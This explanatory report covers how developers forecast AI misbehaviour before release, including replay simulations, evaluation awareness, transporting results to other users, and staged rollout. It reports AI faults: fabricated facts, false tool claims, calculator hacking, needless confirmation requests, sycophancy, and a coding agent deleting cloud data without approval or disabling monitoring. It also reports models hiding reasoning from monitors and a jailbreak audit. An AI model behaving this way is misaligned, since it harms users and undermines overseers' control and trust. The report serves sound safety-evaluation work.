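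4. Fix the grader's instructions for every listed fault. The share of new replies that the grader marks is the forecast of that fault's rate after release.
5. After release, run the same grader on the candidate's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

When past conversations are replayed with a candidate model, the users never see the new replies, so the test can't hurt them, but they can't react to the replies either. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, because these are about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. An auditor can't use this signal to assess the new replies in replayed conversations.

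Williams and colleagues report that their auditor would have found calculator hacking in a replay of GPT-5.1 before release. This is weak evidence that it would find other new faults, because they ran the check afterwards, on one fault that was fairly common. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, but this assumes that the audit catches every new fault that appears at least ten times in the sample.

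The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and the other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies.

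The study used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the Codex coding agent, OpenAI's own employees, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts apply to the remaining traffic, and extending them to businesses or other products requires a separate argument.

### How the forecasts turned out

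The table shows seven of the 20 faults, in replies per 100,000.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
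| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that false claims about tools would triple. It also forecast that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. The simulation missed a rise of about 150% in replies that encourage emotional reliance, one of the harms that OpenAI's October 2025 update had targeted. Williams and colleagues accept that errors as large as the calculator hacking one limit how far a developer can rely on the method.

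Most errors were smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 would typically be about 15 or 7. This error is still large compared with the effect of many updates. The rates of nine of the 20 faults changed by less than 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

OpenAI emphasises a simpler result, whether the simulation correctly predicted that a fault would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, at 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for the hard prompts. The intervals are also calculated as if the cases were independent, although the same faults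 recur across three releases.

Both methods made predictions about the same 13 changes, so they can be compared case by case. In five cases the simulation was right and the hard prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split this one-sided about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concern extremism. None of the four models gave an extremist reply to the hard prompts, so that test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

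The simulation's success on extremism also depended on very few replies. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, or about one extra reply in 200,000 conversations.

The 1.5-fold condition also matters because a developer can't apply it before release. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Without extremism, the totals are 17 and 16 out of 24.

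Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter test in advance. For each fault, they gave the forecast a penalty based on how improbable it made the actual count:

penalty = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of faulty replies among N. They compared the simulation's average penalty with those of two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each fault would stay as common as it was in GPT-5.2, and the other converted GPT-5.4's scores on hard prompts into rates. The table gives the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the simpler forecast.

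| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| Revised after release, before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation forecasts that the researchers made before release did not beat either the hard-prompt forecasts or the "no change" forecast at the usual 5% significance threshold. The researchers then made the replay more realistic, without looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved. After looking, they found a programming error that had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts and a wrong figure for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts that had made "no change" look worse. Correcting both reduced the simulation's advantage. The final comparison with hard prompts has a p-value below 0.05, but they state that this result is not confirmatory.

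The hard-prompt forecasts were also a weak baseline. For each fault, the researchers fitted a line relating test scores to rates in use, with only three earlier models as data points. Nearly all of the simulation's advantage came from three of the nine faults compared. For two of these, extremism and non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had not failed on any hard prompt, so its test scores gave little basis for a forecast.

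The simulation was closer than a prediction of "no change" for 11 of the 20 faults. Its failures on fabricated facts and calculator hacking cancelled out its success on false claims about tools. OpenAI points out that the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 faults that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but "no change" is bound to be wrong by at least that much for those faults.

To decide on an update, a developer also needs the total rate of disallowed content. With the 11 kinds weighted equally, GPT-5.2's total was about 242 per 100,000, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 222, a fall of 8%. The actual total for GPT-5.4 was about 312, a rise of 29%. Some of that rise may have come from changes in what people asked, but a developer who relied on the forecast total would have expected the update to reduce disallowed content slightly.

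### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the live service or because people's conversations change. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these by replaying the model on its own conversations:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ actual rate)

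The first ratio measures the effect of changes in the conversations, including the earlier replies, which GPT-5.2 wrote in one set and GPT-5.4 in the other. The second measures the effect of the replay environment and would equal 1 in a perfect replay.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was their use of different software from the live service to generate replies. They have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search repeated a month later returns different pages.

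This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users will ask. However, the two errors can cancel. If the replay halves a fault's estimated rate and the use of old conversations doubles it, the forecast will be right, and fixing only the replay will make the forecast worse. The split also comes from a single release. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work for a candidate with major new abilities, because people might use them in ways that don't appear in old conversations.

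Conversations and fault rates also change while a single model is in use. For the typical fault, the weekly rate varied more while a model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods.

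In its later forecasts, OpenAI replays the same conversations with both versions and compares the results, so errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. For GPT-5.4, this method would still have missed an increase in faults. Across the nine faults for which the study gives simulated rates for both versions, the simulated total fell by 6% while the actual total rose by 22%.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

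Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it misbehaves on its own initiative). Monitors also searched the reasoning for any thoughts about how someone would grade, reward or monitor the model.

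| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

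A model might still be able to tell real conversations from simulated ones, because the same schoolwork questions could account for the 5% in both. A stronger test would have the detector pick out the real reply when shown one real and one simulated reply side by side. The monitors also can't detect suspicions that the model never writes down.

Evaluation awareness doesn't explain why the simulation did better than hard prompts. OpenAI takes its hard prompts from real conversations too, whereas the traditional tests in this experiment were mostly artificial puzzles, coding tasks and staged temptations to misbehave. Awareness matters more when a developer compares two versions on traditional tests like these. On one such suite, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, reasoned about grading and monitoring somewhat more often than GPT-5.5, though it almost never did so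 on replayed conversations.

### Simulating tools for agents

An AI agent working on code may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. Replaying the task with real tools would let an unreleased model delete data or leak secrets, the harms the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate each tool's responses.

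To make the simulator convincing, the researchers gave it the original run of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. It could run many commands on the copy and return the true result. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, including only tasks for which they had the complete code.

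In one test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra information, that rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the model picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

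A simulation can give the wrong misbehaviour rates even when a judge mistakes it for real use. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks was a more useful check, and it gave rates close to those in real use. But the original run helps most when the candidate repeats what the old model did. When the candidate acts differently, the simulator has to make up more of its responses, and the update is also most likely to have changed the risk in these cases.

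In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol showed serious misbehaviour more often than GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model for real work. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. The similarity between the simulated and real increases supports the method, though some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it made the estimate before seeing the real increase. OpenAI released the model in July, noting that the absolute rates were low.

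### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though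 the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat is therefore good enough to find large differences between models, but most updates produce smaller differences. Averages also hide where WildChat fails. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the six faults most connected with agents and tools than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

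Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Their ranking of 11 of these models almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging conversations that tempt models into serious misbehaviour. They suggest both rankings might mainly reflect common faults such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement would reveal little about serious ones. They acknowledge an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but both judges could share that bias. Other companies would have to compare WildChat's forecasts with their own private traffic to find out whether it predicts their models' fault rates.

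### Forecasts for later releases

OpenAI has published forecasts since GPT-5.4, but has struggled to check them. In April 2026 it estimated that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy, and called the procedure experimental. The GPT-5.6 card in July should have compared such estimates with GPT-5.5's actual rates, but OpenAI wrote that it couldn't make the comparison fairly because it had changed the simulation too much.

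The same card forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and reports no significant change from GPT-5.5, so the gap between 56 and 8.6 probably comes from a change in measurement rather than in the models. A developer that wants to learn from its forecasts has to keep using the old measurement procedure until it can check them against results, even after building a better one.

OpenAI checked the July replay by running GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for dishonesty and similar faults. This tests how faithful the replay is, but not how GPT-5.6 Sol's users would differ from GPT-5.5's.

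For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI tested each fault at a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of tests, so one of these changes may be due to chance. It judged that the rise in sexual content didn't materially change the overall risk. On the hard prompts, the model did no worse on sexual content, but its share of acceptable replies on gore fell from 0.800 to 0.708. The two sets of results are compatible because a model may get worse at handling difficult requests that few people make.

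Outsiders can't rerun the main experiments, and the published commentary has not examined them closely. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the 92% accuracy among its key points, which don't mention that this means 12 of 13 selected cases. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that OpenAI's graph of the coding-agent results is hard to read.

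OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. For disallowed content, the card's section on safe completions gives scores on hard prompts but no forecast for ChatGPT traffic.

OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors have relied on to catch misbehaving coding agents. If the monitor misses a larger share of Astra's faults than of Sol's, flags will fall further than faults. Astra also did better on other alignment tests, and the evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests that pushed it to do so. Astra probably does misbehave less than Sol, but the reduction may be less than half.

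## Carrying a result over to other users and settings

OpenAI's replay forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, and a company that tests an update on adults may want to give it to teenagers. In both cases, the company knows the update's effect in one population but needs to know it in another.

### When an effect carries over

The size or direction of an update's effect can depend on features of users or settings, called *effect modifiers*. If an update makes short conversations safer and long ones more harmful, conversation length is an effect modifier. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) explains that a trial's average effect will probably differ from the average effect in another population if the two populations have different mixes of effect modifiers. A modifier that is equally common in both populations causes no error, and neither does a difference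 between them that is unrelated to the effect.

*Transport* means inferring an effect in one population from evidence gathered in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. In its simplest form, their formula is:

P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of: P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

For an update, y is a harmful reply and x is the version that wrote it. The notation do(x) means that the tester chose the version, so differences between the people who happen to use each version can't distort the comparison. Each z is a group of conversations with the same effect modifiers, such as long conversations in French. P refers to the tested population and P* to the target population. Calculating both versions' harm rates this way and subtracting one from the other gives:

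effect in the target = sum over groups of: effect measured in the group × the group's share of the target

The formula gives the right answer only if testers have recorded every effect modifier whose share differs between the two populations. If they have, the update has the same effect within each group in both populations. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) calls this assumption probably the most important of all. If testers miss such a modifier, the formula still gives an estimate, often with a narrow interval, but the estimate is wrong.

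The formula also requires the test to include every group in the target. Otherwise, the missing group has no measured effect, and any number that software supplies for it is a guess based on other groups. In a medical example from *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022), researchers can't transport a result that depends on a body-mass index above 35 to people who are only at risk of obesity, because none of them has an index that high.

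Pearl and Bareinboim draw *selection diagrams*, in which arrows show what influences what and extra marks show where the two populations differ. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* explains how to read them. With no marks, the measured effect carries over unchanged. If measured features block every path from a mark to the outcome, testers can reweight the results by those features. An app with younger users, for example, has a mark on age. If a mark points straight at the outcome, reweighting can't remove the difference because no feature lies between them. An app with its own safety filter has this kind of mark, on the harmful reply. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) give a procedure that decides whether a result can be carried over and supplies the formula if it can.

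Some statisticians deny that this is new. A blog review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), objects that statisticians already had regression models with interactions, multilevel models (which use data from larger groups to improve estimates for small ones) and poststratification. Poststratification weights each group's result by its share of the population, which is the same arithmetic as the formula above. The diagrams are most useful earlier, when testers have to decide whether the weighting is justified.

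### When the same update helps one service and harms another

Suppose an update cuts harmful replies for most users but triples them for a sensitive group, such as people with an eating disorder.

| Harmful replies per 100,000 conversations | Current version | Candidate version |
|---|---|---|
| Most users | 40 | 20 |
| Sensitive group | 200 | 600 |
| Whole service, 2% sensitive | 43.2 | 31.6 |
| Whole service, 10% sensitive | 56 | 78 |

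The update reduces harm by about a quarter in the service with few sensitive users and increases it by 39% in the service with more of them. If s is the sensitive group's share of conversations, the gain and the loss cancel when 20 × (1 − s) = 400 × s, which gives an s of about 4.8%.

A developer who tested only the first service, and never recorded who was sensitive, would expect harm to fall in the second service too. They would forecast about 44 per 100,000 by subtracting the same 11.6 replies, or about 41 by applying the same 27% reduction, but the true figure is 78.

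Those two forecasts differ because one assumes a constant difference and the other a constant ratio. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* points out that this choice can change which features count as effect modifiers. An update that halved harm for everyone would prevent 20 harmful replies per 100,000 for most users and 100 for the sensitive group. Group membership would modify the difference but not the ratio, so a developer could predict the update's effect on a new service from that service's current harm rate alone. That prediction needs evidence that the ratio is constant. In the earlier example it varies, from 0.5 for most users to 3 for the sensitive group.

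To have an 80% chance of detecting the sensitive group's change at the usual 5% threshold, the developer needs this many of the group's conversations per version:

7.85 × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.006 × 0.994) / 0.004² ≈ 3,900

If the group accounts for 2% of conversations, a random sample would need about 195,000 conversations per version. Oversampling the group would require far fewer, and pairing the versions could at best halve the number needed.

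A smaller random sample can leave the forecast for the second service too imprecise to show whether harmful replies would rise or fall. With 100,000 conversations per version, 2,000 of them from sensitive users, the projected rise of 22 harmful replies per 100,000 has a 95% interval from a fall of about 20 to a rise of about 64. The sensitive group's share is five times larger in the second service, so reweighting also multiplies the chance error from that group by five.

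### Worse replies and worse consequences

Some people may be more sensitive than others because the system behaves worse towards them, as in the example, or because the same reply hurts them more.

Suppose a harmful reply does five times as much damage to a sensitive user as to anyone else. In the service with 2% sensitive users, the update then raises the weighted total from 59.2 to 79.6 per 100,000, even though it reduces the number of harmful replies. With this weighting, the update increases the total in any service where sensitive users account for more than about 1% of conversations.

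Testers have to run a group's conversations through both versions to find out whether the system behaves worse towards that group. If they only want to know whether the same replies hurt that group more than other users, they can regrade replies they already have, as long as the graders know who would receive them.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, isolated the second effect by grading the same replies with and without knowledge of the user. They put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Health care and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI grader scored each reply's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of these clients.

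For a generic user, the replies scored about 5, which the scale defines as safe. For highly vulnerable users, the same replies scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, across all three models and both subjects. On health questions, even medium vulnerability lowered the score to about 4. For users with low vulnerability, scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

People often mention their circumstances, so a chatbot may be able to adapt its replies. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new replies. Scores for replies to highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but were still about a point lower than when the grader knew nothing about the client. Facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than facts that users said they would mention, probably because the two lists were nearly the same.

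The researchers didn't check the AI grader against human experts. A grader told that someone is poor, ill and alone might mark down almost any advice, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment also compares users rather than versions of a model. Still, graders who don't know users' circumstances could miss the harm an update causes. If a candidate began recommending fasting more often, a grader who assumed the user was a healthy adult might pass every reply, including those to people with diabetes.

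### Long conversations with people in distress

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in conversations with users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations that began from 14 openings about conspiracies, mania, psychosis or pseudo-science. Two research assistants scored every reply for four harmful behaviours, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including suggesting outside help.

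In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 had done worse than GPT-4o on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Both results could be right, because the effect of replacing one model with the other may depend on the topic and length of the conversation.

Kirgis and colleagues found direct signs that conversation length matters. Over whole conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and less often afterwards, while GPT-5 started low and peaked near the end. On this measure, GPT-5 would have looked worse than GPT-4o in a test of the first few turns and better in a test of the last few.

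The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two research assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41. The researchers didn't calibrate the simulated user against real conversations. A threefold difference is still large enough to take seriously, but the study can't give a reliable rate for real users in distress.

### The chat product and the programming interface

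Kirgis and colleagues ran the same experiment through OpenAI's API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to a model. Testers usually prefer an API because it lets them automate their work. OpenAI's documentation presents the two API models in the study as ways to evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, whereas GPT-5 showed less through the API than in ChatGPT. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, harmful behaviour fell more than fivefold through the API and about threefold in ChatGPT, so a tester who used only the API would have overstated the improvement for ChatGPT users.

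API results can also go out of date. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5's API model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on the benchmark from which the researchers took their openings. In early October, the API model of the same name showed far more helpful than harmful behaviour. OpenAI's update of 3 October may partly explain the change. A developer that relies on an old result should check that the name still refers to the model that was tested.

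A larger study found the same problem with other companies' models. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chat website. They opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory, and submitted each prompt to both interfaces within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. Most of these benchmarks measure ability rather than harm, but one of the largest gaps was on a test of flattery, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API.

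The choice of interface can change which model looks better. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 1.3 points through the API but lost to it by 3.1 points on the website. The test had only 200 questions, so chance could explain the reversal. Across all nine benchmarks, the correlation between the systems' API and website rankings averaged 0.52, and it was weakest where the systems had similar scores, as successive versions of one model often do.

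Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated copies of the website's hidden instructions. For the five systems they tested this way, the average gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference either. They couldn't confirm that the API and the website ran the same model, so some of the gap may come from different models rather than from filters or instructions. Whatever the cause, these differences change the replies that website users get, so reweighting API results by users' age or by topic can't correct for them.

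### English, French and teenagers in the Canadian audit

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, June 2026), a Canadian audit, tested both interfaces in two languages. It used ten harmful goals, such as obtaining self-harm methods for a teenager or planning an attack. For each goal, an AI attacker opened with a harmless topic and pushed towards the harmful request for up to 20 turns. The attack succeeded if an AI grader judged that a reply fully served the goal. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with 30 runs in each cell.

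| Product | API, English | API, French | Consumer product, English | Consumer product, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67% | 57% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemini | 77% | 47% | 70% | 63% |
| Claude | 0% | 3% | 10% | 3% |
| Meta AI | no public API | no public API | 10% | 0% |

The differences between companies are much larger than those between languages. Steel and colleagues had expected weaker protection in French but found no consistent pattern. ChatGPT's consumer product resisted more attacks than its API. However, the website mostly served a smaller model, so the auditors couldn't say whether the extra protection came from filters or from the model. Meta AI's figures are low partly because a filter often blocked harmless opening messages, and the audit doesn't count such wrongful refusals as harm.

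Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated the API tests on it. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time on the old version and 62% on the new one. The overall change was small because large increases and decreases mostly offset each other.

| Successful attacks on Gemini's API | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| French | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
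| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

If the changes by language are real, the update made Gemini easier to attack in English and harder to attack in French. It would then make Gemini harder to attack overall in a service where more than about 60% of attacks were in French. If all the runs were independent, a difference this large between the two languages' changes would occur by chance about 6% of the time. But the runs repeat the same ten goals up to three times each, so the evidence is weaker than that.

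The changes by type of harm are more striking, although all six cyberbullying runs used the same goal. A mental-health service and a school messaging app could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about this update. Neither could use the percentages to estimate how often harm would occur among its own users, because the attacker imitates a determined user who knows how to get around refusals.

The audit also tested replies to people posing as teenagers. In 2 of 6 attempts, Gemini's consumer product supplied overdose details for a fictional 14-year-old. Steel and colleagues cite another test in which researchers posing as 13-year-olds asked ten chatbots for help planning violence, and eight regularly helped. These results don't show whether the chatbots treat teenagers differently from adults. To learn whether an update affects the two groups differently, a developer would have to run the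 old and new versions on the same conversations, once from an adult's account and once from a teenager's. Graders would then judge how safe each reply is for a user of that age.

Safety results from two languages are weak evidence about others. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on standard safety benchmarks and separately in 18 languages. Doubao 1.8 scored 82% on the benchmarks and 52% on the multilingual test, while Qwen3-VL scored 80% and 64%. A business that replaced Qwen with Doubao would therefore gain 2 points on the benchmarks and lose 12 on the multilingual test. The two tests use different material, so language may not explain the whole reversal.

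### A sepsis model outside its original hospitals

Hospitals faced this problem well before chatbots were common. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, used records from three health systems to develop a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83%, but they found 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

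Differences between the patients probably explain only part of the gap. When Wong and colleagues included scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the figure rose to 80%, close to Epic's own results. Some of the model's apparent success may have come from recognising sepsis after it had started, when a warning is much less useful.

A prediction model carries over to a new setting if patients with the same recorded features have the same risk in both settings. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* gives the example of heart-disease risk among people with the same smoking habits and statin use. Even if this had been true for sepsis, reweighting Epic's original results to match Michigan's patients couldn't have corrected for the difference in how the outcome was timed.

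Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it in care.

### Deciding what can carry over

Before relying on a result in a new setting, a developer can list how that setting differs from the test and deal with each difference separately.

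| How the target differs from the test | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Known groups in different proportions, each well tested | Reweight the group results |
| A known group with too few test conversations | Test more of its conversations, then reweight |
| A feature that nobody recorded, such as conversation length | Label the existing cases, then reweight |
| More vulnerable recipients, or a different definition of harm | Regrade the existing replies |
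| A group or language absent from the test | Don't extrapolate; collect data from it |
| Different filters, instructions, tools or model routing | Don't extrapolate; test that product |

Reweighting also depends on knowing the target's shares. If they are uncertain, the developer can calculate the share at which the update becomes harmful, 4.8% in the example, and judge whether the target could plausibly exceed it. When that is hard to judge, the developer needs better information about the users before more test conversations.

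Medical researchers sometimes combine trial data with records from the target population, which *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) notes can help when the trial lacks some groups. But before releasing an update, a developer only has records of target users using the current version, so it can't learn the update's effect this way.

Requiring separate evidence for every group would stop many updates that help nearly everyone. Dividing users by 18 languages, adult or teenager, in distress or not, and two interfaces gives 144 groups. At 3,900 conversations per group, the developer would have to grade about 560,000 conversations for each version. In the service with 2% sensitive users, each 100,000 conversations during the delay would include about 12 harmful replies that the update would have prevented.

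A developer can reduce this burden by working out which untested groups could overturn the result. Suppose the update prevents 20 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations in the tested groups. An untested group that accounts for 0.1% of conversations could cancel that gain only if its rate of harmful replies rose by about 20 percentage points. The rise needed is about 1 point for a group with a 2% share and about 0.2 points for a group with a 10% share. Multilevel models can then provide rough estimates for small groups that resemble well-tested ones.

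This calculation covers only the total, so developers still need separate evidence for small groups that face severe harm. Collecting it may not cost much. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on API fees for their whole audit, though that excludes the university computer they used and the staff time spent on human review.

When the trial and target populations overlap too little, another option is to change the target. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) suggests adjusting the target on only some features instead of discarding everyone who doesn't match. A developer could similarly limit a release to the languages it has tested while still covering users of every age.

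The developer could also keep the sensitive group on the current version and give everyone else the update. In the example, harmful replies would fall to 23.6 per 100,000 in the first service and 38 in the second, lower than if everyone used either version. But the developer has to identify the sensitive users. In the second service, it would need to identify at least 55% of them to do better than with no update, even if it never misidentified anyone else as sensitive.

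Outsiders can't tell whether companies meet such a standard for teenagers. Steel and colleagues report that none of the four products verifies age at sign-up. OpenAI and Meta estimate users' ages from their behaviour and other signals, and Anthropic asks for proof if it later detects signs that a user is under 18. None of the companies discloses an error rate.

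## Releasing in stages and deciding to roll back

A developer that can't test every group and product in advance can still limit how many people use the candidate version at first. It can begin with an A/B test in which a small random share of users get the candidate. In a *staged release*, it raises that share in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10% and then to everyone, as long as harm doesn't increase. Before the release, the developer writes a *stopping rule*, which specifies the evidence that will halt it. *Rollback* means returning users to the earlier version.

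In live use, people respond to the candidate's own replies, so the developer can see how a conversation develops over twenty turns, which replaying old conversations can't show. The candidate also runs on the real servers with the real tools and filters, and people with bad intentions start looking for its weaknesses. But any harm now happens to real people, and the developer will overlook that harm if it measures the wrong thing.

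### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a release that went wrong after favourable results in tests and a user trial. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since putting the model into ChatGPT in May 2024. For such updates, it often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them.

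In the last part of training, the model writes replies, *reward signals* score them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The new model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

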